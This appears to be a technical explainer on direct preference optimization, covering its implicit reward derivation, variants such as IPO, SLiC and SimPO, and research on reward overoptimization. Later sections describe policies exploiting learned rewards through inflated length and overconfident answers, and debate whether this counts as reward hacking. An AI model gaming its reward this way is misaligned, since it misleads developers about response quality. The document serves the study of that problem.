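# Implicit Reward Models in Direct Preference Optimization

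## How a language model's probabilities serve as a reward

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on human preferences. Many of the ways a model trained only to predict text might continue a prompt are poor answers, so developers train it further to give responses people like. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses two networks. One learns to score responses, and the other, the language model, learns to write responses that score well. DPO trains the language model without the scoring network. Rafael Rafailov, Archit Sharma and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), and the paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", describes almost literally what they proved.

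A language model assigns a probability, written π(y | x), to every possible response y to a prompt x. It produces a response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The logarithm of that product is a sum, which can be computed with one pass through the network. The policy is the model being trained, and the reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of it from before this training began. The grader is whatever assigns the reward during training. RLHF uses a separate network as the grader, while DPO uses the policy itself, measured against the reference model.

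### Preference pairs and the two-stage pipeline

The raw material for both methods is the preference pair: a prompt, two responses, and a note of which one a judge liked better. The judge may be a person or another model. Pairs are easy to collect, but they carry no numbers, and a training algorithm needs numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every response has some hidden reward r and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference:

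P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

When two responses have equal rewards, a judge is equally likely to choose either. With a gap of 1, the judge chooses the response with the higher reward about 73% of the time, and with a gap of 2, about 88%. Since only the difference matters, adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reward Bias Substitution* that comparisons determine a reward only up to a shift that depends on the prompt, no matter how many comparisons are collected. DPO works because of this ambiguity.

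The two-stage pipeline, as Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, lay it out, starts from a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), meaning training on examples of good answers. Developers sample pairs of answers from this model and have people pick the better one. In the first stage they train an explicit reward model on those choices. This is usually a language model with an extra output that gives a single number, and training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as likely as possible under Bradley-Terry. For each pair, with y_w the preferred response and y_l the other, it minimizes

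−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

In the second stage the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of whatever scored well. The policy does not get to chase the score freely, though. The objective has two parts:

maximize (average reward of the policy's responses) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average of log(π / π_ref) over responses the policy generates. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as the policy puts more weight on responses that the reference model would seldom produce. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. Developers include the penalty because the reward model was trained on responses roughly like those the reference model generates, and nobody has checked its scores on very different ones. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so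 doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

Reinforcement learning can run without the KL penalty, and now often does. In *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, Pan (2026) read the technical reports of 13 open-weight models with at least 100 billion parameters and found that 4 had removed the penalty. TRL, a popular open-source training library, sets the penalty's coefficient to zero by default for this kind of training. DPO cannot drop the penalty, because its derivation depends on it.

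### Deriving the loss

Take one prompt and some fixed reward r, and ask which policy does best on the penalized objective. Written out as a sum over all possible responses, the objective is

Σ π(y | x) · [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

Now define a new distribution by taking the reference model and multiplying each response's probability by exp(r/β), then dividing by whatever total makes the probabilities add up to one:

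π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

Substituting this definition into the sum and collecting terms turns the objective into β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_r). The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and equals zero only when π equals π_r, so π_r is the best policy. It is the reference model reweighted toward high-reward responses, more strongly when β is small.

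This formula is older than DPO. It is hard to use directly because Z sums over every response the model could write. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible 100-token responses, so computing the sum is infeasible.

DPO's move is to read the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

In other words, anyone who has the optimal policy can recover the reward that it is optimal for, apart from the awkward last term. But that term depends only on the prompt. It is exactly the kind of shift that preference pairs cannot detect. When the expression goes into the Bradley-Terry formula for two responses to the same prompt, β log Z(x) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and it cancels. What remains contains only probabilities that a computer can work out. The last step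 is to put the policy in training, π, where the unknown optimal policy stood, and fit it to the recorded choices just as one would fit a reward model:

loss = −log σ( β log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) )

The quantity β log(π / π_ref) is the implicit reward. It is positive if training has made a response more likely than it was under the reference model, and negative if less likely. Each pair of responses requires only four log-probabilities, one for each response under each of the two models. DPO does not train a reward network first, and in the original version the policy does not generate responses during training, because they are already in the dataset. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the KL penalty enters implicitly, through the reference model in the denominator.

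At the first step the policy and the reference model are the same, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a loss of log 2, about 0.69. Each update raises the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the other one. Each pair's gradient is weighted by β times σ(−m), where m is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the other, so a pair in the wrong order gets more weight than one that is already well separated in the right order.

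### A small example

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The true rewards of the responses are 0, 1 and 2, and β is 1.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Optimal policy | log(policy / reference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | −1.03 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 | −0.03 |
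| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 | 0.97 |

The fourth column adds up to Z, about 2.79, and dividing each entry by Z gives the optimal policy. Each log-ratio in the last column is lower than the true reward (0, 1 or 2) by log Z, about 1.03. Because this offset is the same for every response, the differences between log-ratios exactly match the differences between rewards, and a preference pair carries information only about those differences.

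This policy is a compromise between increasing reward and staying close to the reference model. Its average reward is 1.35 and its KL divergence from the reference model is 0.32, for a penalized score of 1.03. Staying with the reference model would score 0.70. Always answering C would earn the full reward of 2 but incur a penalty of 1.61, leaving 0.39. With β at 10, the best policy stays close to the reference model (0.46, 0.31, 0.23), and with β at 0.1, it picks C more than 99.9% of the time.

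DPO produces the same distribution without access to the rewards. In its preference data, C would beat B in about 73% of comparisons, B would beat A in about 73%, and C would beat A in about 88%. The loss is lowest when the implicit rewards reproduce those percentages, which requires gaps of 1, 1 and 2 between them. Given the reference model, only one probability distribution over the three responses produces those gaps, and it is the one in the table.

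### Every policy is the optimum of its own implicit reward

The derivation began with a reward and ended with a policy, but it can start from the other end. Take any policy π whatever, compute its implicit reward, and ask which policy q would do best if that implicit reward were the thing to maximize, under the same β and the same reference model. The objective is

average over q of β log(π / π_ref) − β KL(q ‖ π_ref)

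The reference model cancels between the two terms, leaving −β KL(q ‖ π). Its maximum is zero, reached only when q = π, so the policy π already maximizes the KL-penalized objective for its own implicit reward.

A DPO policy is optimal for its own implicit reward however good or bad its responses are, even if it was trained on pairs with randomly assigned labels. In the two-stage pipeline, the policy may still fall short of the best one for its reward model, and further reinforcement learning will bring it closer. DPO has no such gap, so if the policy's responses are bad, the fault must lie in the implicit reward, which gives those responses exactly the rewards that make it optimal to write them at that rate.

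Call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by a shift that depends on the prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* also proves that every class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one of the form β log(π / π_ref) for some policy π. In the example, (0, 1, 2) and (−1.03, −0.03, 0.97) belong to the same class, and the second is the member for which Z equals 1. So a policy can in principle express, through its log-ratio, any preferences that a Bradley-Terry reward can.

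In principle, that is, because the argument needs an assumption about how expressive the policy is. The closed-form optimum is the best among all probability distributions, and the paper's appendix accordingly derives it for a "non-parametric policy class". A real network has a fixed number of parameters and can represent only some distributions. (The argument also needs the reference model to give every response a probability above zero, but language models do that anyway.)

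When this assumption fails, the identity above still holds, since it concerns a policy that exists, but the equivalence with the two-stage pipeline does not. With limited networks, the pipeline fits the best reward that the reward network can represent, then searches for the representable policy closest to that reward's optimum. DPO searches only among rewards that are log-ratios of representable policies, so it cannot learn a preference as a reward if the network cannot express it as a policy. The two methods may therefore end at different policies.

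### Relatives of DPO

DPO is one of what Rafailov and colleagues call direct alignment algorithms. The algorithms they study use the same implicit reward but apply different functions to the gap m between the preferred and the dispreferred response. IPO (identity preference optimization) uses a quadratic function, and SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) uses a hinge function, which is flat beyond a certain point.

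| Method | Loss on the gap m | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(m) | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| IPO | (m − 1)² | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − m) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows the practical difference. Under DPO, a wider gap always lowers the loss. SLiC's loss stops changing once the gap passes 1, and IPO penalizes a gap that overshoots its target. IPO's designers chose this because they thought the logistic loss enforces the KL penalty too weakly.

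SimPO (simple preference optimization) differs more from DPO because it also changes the reward. It drops the reference model and defines the reward as β times the average log-probability per token, (β / |y|) · log π(y | x), where |y| is the length of the response. It then trains the model so that the preferred response's reward exceeds the other's by a set margin. Dropping the reference model saves memory, and averaging over tokens removes one source of bias toward long responses. However, the identity from the previous section no longer holds, so a SimPO policy is not in general the penalized optimum of its own reward. Researchers still use these variants. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), for example, compares SimPO and DPO with plain supervised fine-tuning and with ORPO, which combines supervised learning with a preference term based on odds ratios.

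### How much people use these methods in 2026

In open technical reports, DPO is a common stage of post-training (the training a model gets after it has learned from raw text), but seldom the main one. Most of the effort has moved to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether a mathematical answer is right or whether code passes its tests, so preferences are less needed for such tasks. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, reports that preference tuning is often skipped entirely for reasoning and agent work. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that going straight to verifiable rewards spared its team from training a reward model whose noise could dominate the learning signal. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) likewise describes supervised fine-tuning followed by four stages of reinforcement learning.

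Other teams use DPO alongside verifiable rewards. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open model family, applies supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, and finds that this sequence gives better overall results than skipping DPO. Most of Olmo 3's preference data involve no human judgment. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), in 125,000 of the pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter model is automatically labeled better than one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) reuses preference data built the same way. Its first attempt at DPO lowered the model's benchmark accuracy, and DPO helped only after the team turned off two mechanisms that balance the load between parts of the network.

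The strongest recent evidence for DPO comes from *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a Swiss open model that was trained with DPO after reinforcement learning. On IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 85.8 after reinforcement learning and 89.6 after DPO. At 70 billion parameters, DPO raised the score on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended answers, from 25.9 to 59.4, while response length rose from 253 to 495 tokens. Graders of open-ended answers tend to prefer longer ones, so some of the AlpacaEval gain may reflect length rather than quality.

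Apertus also shows how far practice has moved from the original recipe. Its smaller model trains online, on responses it has just written. According to *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026), the policy writes 12 replies to a prompt, a separate 27-billion-parameter model scores them, and the best and worst become a preference pair. The larger model only labels the pairs. The reward that shapes the policy is still the policy's own log-ratio, fitted to those labels, so the 8-billion-parameter policy still has an 8-billion-parameter reward model.

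*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an open recipe from Amazon that ends with reinforcement learning against an explicit reward model. The team preferred this to DPO because the reward applies to the policy's current responses rather than a fixed set of old ones. The policy has 106 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active for any given token, and the reward model has 8 billion. The team put this stage last because they considered a learned reward easy to exploit and wanted the policy to train against it as briefly as possible.

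### Overoptimization, and two meanings of capacity

Overoptimization occurs when further optimizing a policy against a learned reward makes its responses worse, even as their scores continue to rise. Experiments measure the true quality of the responses with a gold reward, the standard that the learned reward is meant to approximate. The gold reward is often the judgment of a much larger model.

Rafailov and colleagues give two usual explanations for how a policy in the two-stage pipeline can earn high reward without producing better responses. The reward model has to score responses unlike any it was trained on, and it gives some bad ones high scores. Or it has learned to reward a feature that only correlates with quality, such as length, and the policy then produces that feature in excess. Both explanations are compatible with a suspicion that the reward model is too small. An 8-billion-parameter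 reward model seems too small to grade a 106-billion-parameter policy, because the larger network can produce distinctions that the smaller one cannot detect, and reinforcement learning is good at finding the ones that raise the reward.

Direct alignment algorithms, including DPO, also overoptimize. As the policy moves further from the reference model, quality rises and then falls. If the root cause were a policy outgrowing a separate reward model, DPO should not have this problem, because its policy and reward model share the same parameters and change together with every update. As the identity above shows, the policy also has no unexploited reward left to find. *Direct Preference Optimization* left open what overoptimization would look like in its setting. Rafailov and colleagues, who investigated it, call the result puzzling because in theory these methods are ordinary supervised learning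 of a reward that also yields the optimal policy.

Distinguishing two senses of "capacity" resolves part of the puzzle. Relative capacity is the grader's size or expressive power compared with the policy's, and absolute capacity is its size or expressive power compared with what the true reward requires. DPO gives the grader the same capacity as the policy by construction, but it doesn't ensure that this is enough to represent the true reward. A one-billion-parameter policy gets a one-billion-parameter grader, and if judging the responses well takes more than that, the policy and grader fall short in the same cases.

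In the three-response example, suppose the network is too small to separate B from C, so the two responses get the same log-ratio whatever its parameters. If all three pairs are equally common in the data, DPO's best fit gives A an implicit reward of 0 and the other two 1.42 each (up to the usual shift). The resulting policy puts 0.19 on A, 0.48 on B and 0.32 on C. This policy is exactly optimal for its own implicit reward, but its average true reward is 1.13, compared with 1.35 for an unrestricted policy. Lowering β doesn't close the gap. As β approaches zero, the restricted policy's average approaches 1.4, while the unrestricted policy's approaches 2.

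This example shows a shortfall rather than overoptimization, because quality never declines. Quality would decline only if the grader's mistakes favored responses worse than those the reference model already produced. A network that is too small could make such mistakes, but so could a large one whose preference data never included the responses it misjudges.

If overoptimization depended on the grader's capacity relative to the policy's, direct alignment algorithms should avoid it at every size, but they don't. If it depends on the grader's absolute capacity, it should shrink as policy and grader grow together, and a small policy should do better with a separate, larger grader.

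## The evidence that direct methods still overoptimize

The main evidence comes from Rafailov and colleagues, who trained 63 policies to summarize Reddit posts and tracked each one's quality and its distance from its reference model. Their dataset, TL;DR, contains human preferences between about 92,000 pairs of short summaries.

The policies were Pythia models, a family of open language models, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The team fine-tuned each on TL;DR summaries and froze a copy as the reference model. Then they trained each size for one epoch (a single pass through the pairs) with DPO, IPO or SLiC, at seven values of β, where a smaller β means a looser penalty.

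Each policy summarized 256 posts kept out of training. GPT-4 Turbo, a much larger model from OpenAI, compared each summary with the one in the dataset. The two appeared in random order because such judges can favor an answer for its position. A policy's win rate, the share of these comparisons it wins, measures its quality and serves as the gold reward here.

### Win rate rises, then falls

Under all three losses, the win rate of a policy's summaries first rises and then falls as its KL divergence from the reference model increases.

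The same thing happens over time within a single run. Under loose penalties, most policies reached their best win rate after about 25% of the epoch and got worse from there, while their KL divergence kept growing. The team trained on 128 pairs at a time, so an epoch is about 720 updates and the peak came some 180 updates in. For the first 150 of those, the learning rate was still climbing to its full value. (They evaluated only a few checkpoints per run, so the true peak may lie somewhat earlier or later.)

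With 256 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so any single curve is weak evidence. The case for overoptimization is stronger because the curves have the same shape under three losses and, to different degrees, at three model sizes.

The hump also appears when the divergence is measured in the other direction. The usual divergence, KL(π ‖ π_ref), averages over responses that the policy writes. The reverse, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over responses that the reference model writes, and it grows as the policy becomes less likely to write them. The team estimated it from the implicit rewards of the preferred summaries, which resemble the reference model's own output because of the earlier fine-tuning. These rewards drop below zero during training, which means the policy becomes less likely than the reference model to write the summaries that people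 preferred. Win rate still improves at first as this happens, and declines only later.

### Differences by size and by loss

At the same β, the smallest policy, with 1 billion parameters, moved much further from its reference model than the larger ones did, reached lower win rates, and began to decline almost at once. The 6.9-billion-parameter policy declined less, and with IPO it showed little or no decline.

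This result would be expected if the grader's absolute capacity mattered. But the policy is its own grader in these methods, so the experiment enlarged both together and cannot separate the effect of judging summaries better from that of writing them better. A larger model also starts from a better reference model.

DPO and SLiC behaved alike, even though SLiC's loss goes flat once the gap m between the two implicit rewards reaches 1. The gap is β times a difference in log-ratios, so with β at 0.05, for example, the loss goes flat only when that difference reaches 20. By then, training has multiplied the odds of the preferred response over the other by e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, so the limit restrains very little. IPO has its target at the same distance but penalizes overshooting it. IPO policies stayed closer to the reference model at a given β and were less prone to decline, as the method's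 designers had argued.

### The fitted curve

Rafailov and colleagues then fitted a formula to the humps:

R(d) = d(α − β log d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here α and β are constants chosen to fit the data, and this β is not the penalty coefficient. The formula comes from earlier work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton on explicit reward models, where R was the gold reward. Rafailov and colleagues replaced it with the win rate. The square root makes d behave like a distance, because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change in the policy.

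The curve rises steeply from zero, but each further step gains less than the one before. The derivative is zero at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the curve peaks. The curve returns to zero at d = exp(α/β), which is e (about 2.7) times as far out. For example, if α/β is 3, the peak is at a distance of 7.4 (a KL divergence of 55), and the gain is gone at a distance of 20 (a KL divergence of about 400).

This formula fits the win rates about as well as a quadratic in d does. Its error is half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence itself, but that is a weak comparison, because a quadratic in KL is nearly flat in d at the start and cannot reproduce the quick early gains. The formula and the quadratic in d are similar around the peak but differ further out, where the quadratic returns to zero at twice the peak distance and the formula at 2.7 times.

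The data show a rise and then a fall, but not which law the curve follows. Many single-humped curves would fit, so the good fit is also weak evidence that DPO and the two-stage pipeline fail for the same reason.

### Accuracy and loss do not predict quality

A team training with DPO can't rely on the training loss or the accuracy of the implicit reward (the share of pairs in which it scores the preferred response higher) to stop at the peak. Rafailov and colleagues found little or no correlation between accuracy and win rate under DPO and SLiC. Under IPO they found a weak positive correlation, but it came entirely from model size, because larger models both rank pairs better and write better summaries. Among policies of the same size, accuracy did not predict win rate. The loss was no more useful, although in ordinary pretraining a lower loss usually goes with a better model.

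Accuracy and loss can diverge from win rate because they are measured on the responses in the dataset, while win rate is measured on the responses the policy writes. As the policy moves away from the reference model, its responses become a different kind of text from those in the dataset. To find the peak in win rate, a team has to sample from the policy and have the samples judged, which removes some of the convenience that made DPO attractive.

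### Other models and other judges

These results covered only one family of models and one task, so Rafailov and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset of conversations with an assistant. They tested only DPO and SLiC, and both showed the same trend.

A bigger worry is that GPT-4 scored the results, while people supplied the preferences in TL;DR. If GPT-4's judgments of summaries differ from theirs, the curve might fall even as the policy learns human preferences better.

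*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) rules out that possibility by using the same gold reward model, trained on summary quality, to label the TL;DR pairs and to judge the policies. With a weak penalty (β = 0.01), the scores of Llama-3.2-3B policies trained with DPO and most of the modified versions tested still peaked after 30 to 40% of the data and then declined. Some modified losses, including the one the paper proposes, reduced the decline.

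Later variants also show a weaker form of the pattern. *AlphaDPO* (2024) introduces a method related to SimPO and tracks it over four checkpoints. The method's performance falls modestly as KL divergence grows.

The largest policy that Rafailov and colleagues trained has 6.9 billion parameters, and they say they lacked the computing power to train a larger one. In their data the decline gets milder with size, but three sizes are too few to tell whether it would disappear at 70 billion parameters or just start later. Reports on large production models seldom help, because they usually give scores only for the point where the team stopped training. For example, the 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus improved with DPO, but its training may have stopped before performance peaked.

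### Length as the worked case

Length is the easiest feature to catch a policy exploiting because it can be measured by counting tokens. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on TL;DR and on the Helpful and Harmless conversations. People only slightly preferred longer responses in these datasets. Preferred summaries average 37.9 tokens and rejected ones 35.2, while the averages for the conversations are 79.6 and 75.7. Yet the DPO policies wrote answers about twice as long on average, well outside the range of the data, and the answers got longer as the KL penalty was loosened.

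Since a DPO policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, the reward must favor those long answers. Park and colleagues checked this by regressing implicit reward on length. They found little or no relation on the dataset's responses, which are the data normally used to test a reward model, but length explained 30 to 46% of the variance in reward on the policy's own responses.

Some of that correlation is arithmetic. An implicit reward is a sum over tokens, and in text that the policy itself writes, each token adds, on average, the KL divergence at that step, which is never negative. Longer responses therefore tend to get more reward even if training has taught no preference for length. This effect should get stronger as the policy moves away from the reference model, but Rafailov and colleagues found the reverse when they ran the same kind of regression across model sizes and checkpoints.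 Length explained more of the reward when the KL divergence was small, and far more in the 1-billion-parameter policy than in the two larger ones. They suggest that a policy with little capacity, or little room to move away from the reference model, relies on simple features.

If length is the trouble, one can subtract it. Park and colleagues assumed that the policy should maximize reward minus α per token and reworked the DPO derivation accordingly. With m again standing for the gap between the two implicit rewards, the loss becomes

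−log σ( m + α|y_w| − α|y_l| )

If the preferred response is 10 tokens longer and α is 0.05, the length terms contribute 0.5 to the gap, so the log-ratios need to contribute 0.5 less. In effect, the length terms account for part of each human choice, and the loss trains the policy on the rest.

The penalty worked well on the conversations. Over two epochs of training, plain DPO nearly doubled the length of its answers and reached its best win rate within the first 10% of the first epoch, then stopped improving. The penalized policy improved throughout. It finished with a higher win rate than plain DPO, answers almost half as long, and less than 40% of the KL divergence. Park and colleagues concluded that plain DPO had peaked early because it was exploiting GPT-4's bias toward long answers.

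When Rafailov and colleagues added the length penalty to the 2.8-billion-parameter model on TL;DR summaries, however, performance still rose and then fell. The penalty may even have worsened the overoptimization, and at small KL divergences the penalized policy did worse than the plain one. Nguyen and colleagues also saw length-penalized DPO decline on TL;DR. GPT-4's bias toward long answers can't easily explain the decline, because that bias should help hide a decline in a policy whose answers keep getting longer.

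Whether the penalty improves a policy at a given β also depends on the judge. Lamparth and colleagues point out that in Park and colleagues' TL;DR results, the penalty lowered the win rate from about 56% to about 45% at β = 0.05. Park and colleagues called the change statistically insignificant, but with 256 answers per policy it is about two and a half standard errors, and Lamparth and colleagues count it as a real loss. GPT-4 may have marked the summaries down for being shorter. On the Helpful and Harmless conversations, Nguyen and colleagues found that adding the penalty raised the win rate from 81.8% to 83.9% when a trained reward model was the judge, but lowered it from 71.1% to 58.0% when GPT-4 was.

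### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

Rafailov and colleagues infer from the surviving hump that their policies exploit features other than length, but they do not identify them. Lamparth and colleagues show how a length penalty can itself push a policy toward another feature. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning against an explicit reward model with 8 billion parameters, and subtracted a per-token penalty from the reward. They repeated each setting with four random seeds.

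| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean response length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the policy states in its answers | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

With the length penalty, responses got shorter, as intended, but they also became more confident and less often correct. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at the starting model's levels, so the penalty caused the change. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a team that checked only length and MMLU would have considered the penalty a success.

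Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Hedging takes words, and reward models tend to treat unhedged answers as confident and score them higher. When length is penalized, the policy drops its hedges, and the pressure that used to lengthen its answers now makes them overconfident. The loss of accuracy might also occur because a policy trained to be brief may leave out steps that would have helped it reach the right answer.

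They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a correction that worked from one that moved the bias elsewhere (substitution), even if the true rewards are known. The same correction to the same reward can help with one reference model and do harm with another. Detecting substitution requires measuring several features at once in the trained policies' outputs. They found that none of 30 published attempts to correct such biases included enough information to rule it out.

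Lamparth and colleagues' experiment used an explicit reward model. They extend the theory to DPO by treating the implicit reward as the flawed reward, and at its ideal optimum, Park and colleagues' penalty has the same form as theirs. But nobody has yet observed a DPO policy replacing one bias with another in a comparable experiment. Lamparth and colleagues say the lower TL;DR win rate could be either substitution or overcorrection, because Park and colleagues did not measure other features such as confidence.

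### Reward hacking or overfitting

Researchers disagree about what to call the decline. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) classifies it as reward hacking and counts DPO as a case of overoptimization, in which the proxy score keeps rising while quality falls. Rafailov and colleagues are more careful and write that reward hacking is "not well-defined" for these methods, since there is no separate proxy score to track. Perhaps the decline is only the result of the policy overfitting.

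The decline in quality in these experiments doesn't closely match ordinary overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training examples and does worse on new examples of the same kind. The decline begins within the first epoch, before the policy has trained on any preference pair twice. Overfitting should also lower accuracy on held-out pairs as quality falls, but that accuracy does not track quality.

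A textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), offers a broader notion that fits better. It compares how well a reward predicts preferences between responses like those in the training data with how well it predicts preferences between responses from the optimized policy, and it treats reward hacking as a consequence of the gap. The idea applies to direct methods as much as to explicit reward models, since both have to extrapolate once the policy writes things that were rare in the data. (Many different policies fit the same pairs equally well, so the pairs do little to guide that extrapolation.)

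The proxy score is also less elusive than it seems. Let π_p be the policy at its peak and π_e the policy at the end of the same run. Now grade the responses of both with the final implicit reward, β log(π_e / π_ref). On average, the final policy's responses score higher than the peak policy's by

β · [ KL(π_e ‖ π_ref) − KL(π_p ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_p ‖ π_e) ]

In the experiments, the divergence from the reference model grew almost continuously, so the first term is larger than the second, and the third is never negative. The final grader therefore always scores the final policy's summaries higher than those from the peak, while GPT-4 gives them a lower win rate. This combination of a higher score and a lower win rate meets the survey's definition of overoptimization.

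In the two-stage pipeline, the reward model stays fixed while optimization pushes the policy toward responses that the model overrates. Offline DPO has no such search against a fixed target, because its implicit reward changes with every update. The implicit reward from the checkpoint at peak performance might not score later summaries higher. The update that made a bad summary more likely also raised its reward, so the policy was not exploiting an error that already existed. This is a good reason to avoid the term "reward hacking" here if it is reserved for exploiting a fixed reward model. The implicit reward is still wrong about which responses are better, however, and its errors involve responses that were not in the training data.

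## The view that the grader's capacity is the limit

The implicit reward is inaccurate for responses that were rare in the training data, perhaps because the network that computes it is too small. A network with too little capacity captures only part of what makes a response good. The missing part may matter little at first but a great deal once the policy has moved away from the reference model.

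People support this view with two arguments. The first is about the grader's size, measured in parameters, and rests on experiments with explicit reward models. The second is about expressiveness, meaning which rewards a policy can represent at all, and rests mainly on proofs about DPO itself.

### Larger graders put off the decline

The evidence on size goes back to Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, who measured how far a policy can optimize a learned reward before quality suffers. Asking people to judge every stage would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took their place. This gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. The team trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. These graders had between 3 million and 3 billion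 parameters. (Two even smaller ones did little better than chance, and the team left them out.)

The team optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each grader in two ways. One was reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-N sampling, in which the policy generates N responses and the grader picks the one it scores highest. Increasing N strengthens the optimization without changing the policy.

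The paper's appendix shows best-of-N results for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", using a grader with 12 million parameters. From 10 samples, the grader picked "A sponge", which it scored 0.23 and the gold model scored 0.48. From 100 samples, it picked a sentence about tornadoes, which it scored 0.90 and the gold model scored −0.34. Results for a single question are erratic, though. From 30,000 samples, the grader picked an answer about potholes that the gold model scored higher than "A sponge".

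Averaged over many questions, the gold reward rises smoothly and then falls. For reinforcement learning, it follows the curve d(α − b log d), where b is the coefficient that both papers call β. Rafailov and colleagues later fitted the same curve to DPO.

One value of α fits graders of every size. The value of b falls roughly with the logarithm of the grader's parameter count. Graders of all sizes therefore produce similar gains at first, but the decline starts later with a larger grader.

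Small changes in b have a large effect on the peak. In the earlier example, where α/b is 3 and the peak is at a distance of 7.4, cutting b by a fifth moves the peak to 15.6 and makes it about 70% higher.

For best-of-N, the curve is d(α − b d), and both coefficients change smoothly with grader size. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000, then used it to correctly predict the results up to N = 60,000.

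If the grader's score were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, picking high-scoring responses would partly mean picking lucky noise. The gold reward would then rise more slowly than the score, but it would not fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the observed fall in gold reward mainly to errors on responses unlike those the grader was trained on. They interpret the lower b of larger graders as greater robustness to such responses, so on their account extra capacity helps by improving extrapolation.

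### Enlarging the policy made little difference

If overoptimization came from the policy being too large for its grader, a larger policy should overoptimize more against the same grader. Gao and colleagues tested this by replacing the 1.2-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter one and keeping the 12-million-parameter grader. The larger policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between the grader's score and the gold reward, which measures how far the policy exploits the grader, was also almost the same.

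The team got similar results with graders of 12 million and 3 billion parameters. The smaller grader was tiny next to both policies, so its results alone may not show whether being larger than the grader matters. The 3-billion-parameter grader is two and a half times the size of the smaller policy and half the size of the larger one, and the two policies still showed no clear difference in overoptimization.

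Gao and colleagues were surprised by this and offer only a tentative explanation. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty amounts to updating a prior, the initial policy, based on the reward. A larger policy may be a more accurate prior without optimizing any harder against the grader. Two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend, but these results, which don't involve DPO, are evidence against the view that the limit is the grader's capacity relative to the policy's.

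### Whether size is the cause

In the experiments on grader size, the gold model is itself a network with the same GPT-3 architecture as the graders, so a 3-billion-parameter grader may imitate it more easily than it would imitate people. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that correlations between reward models could keep their results from carrying over to real preferences.

Size may also matter only because larger graders learn the preferences better. Gao and colleagues suspected that two graders with the same loss on held-out pairs would be equally robust, whether they reached that loss with more parameters or more data, and found weak evidence for this. Size could not fully replace data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, graders of every size performed close to chance, and larger graders did not need many fewer comparisons to improve on that.

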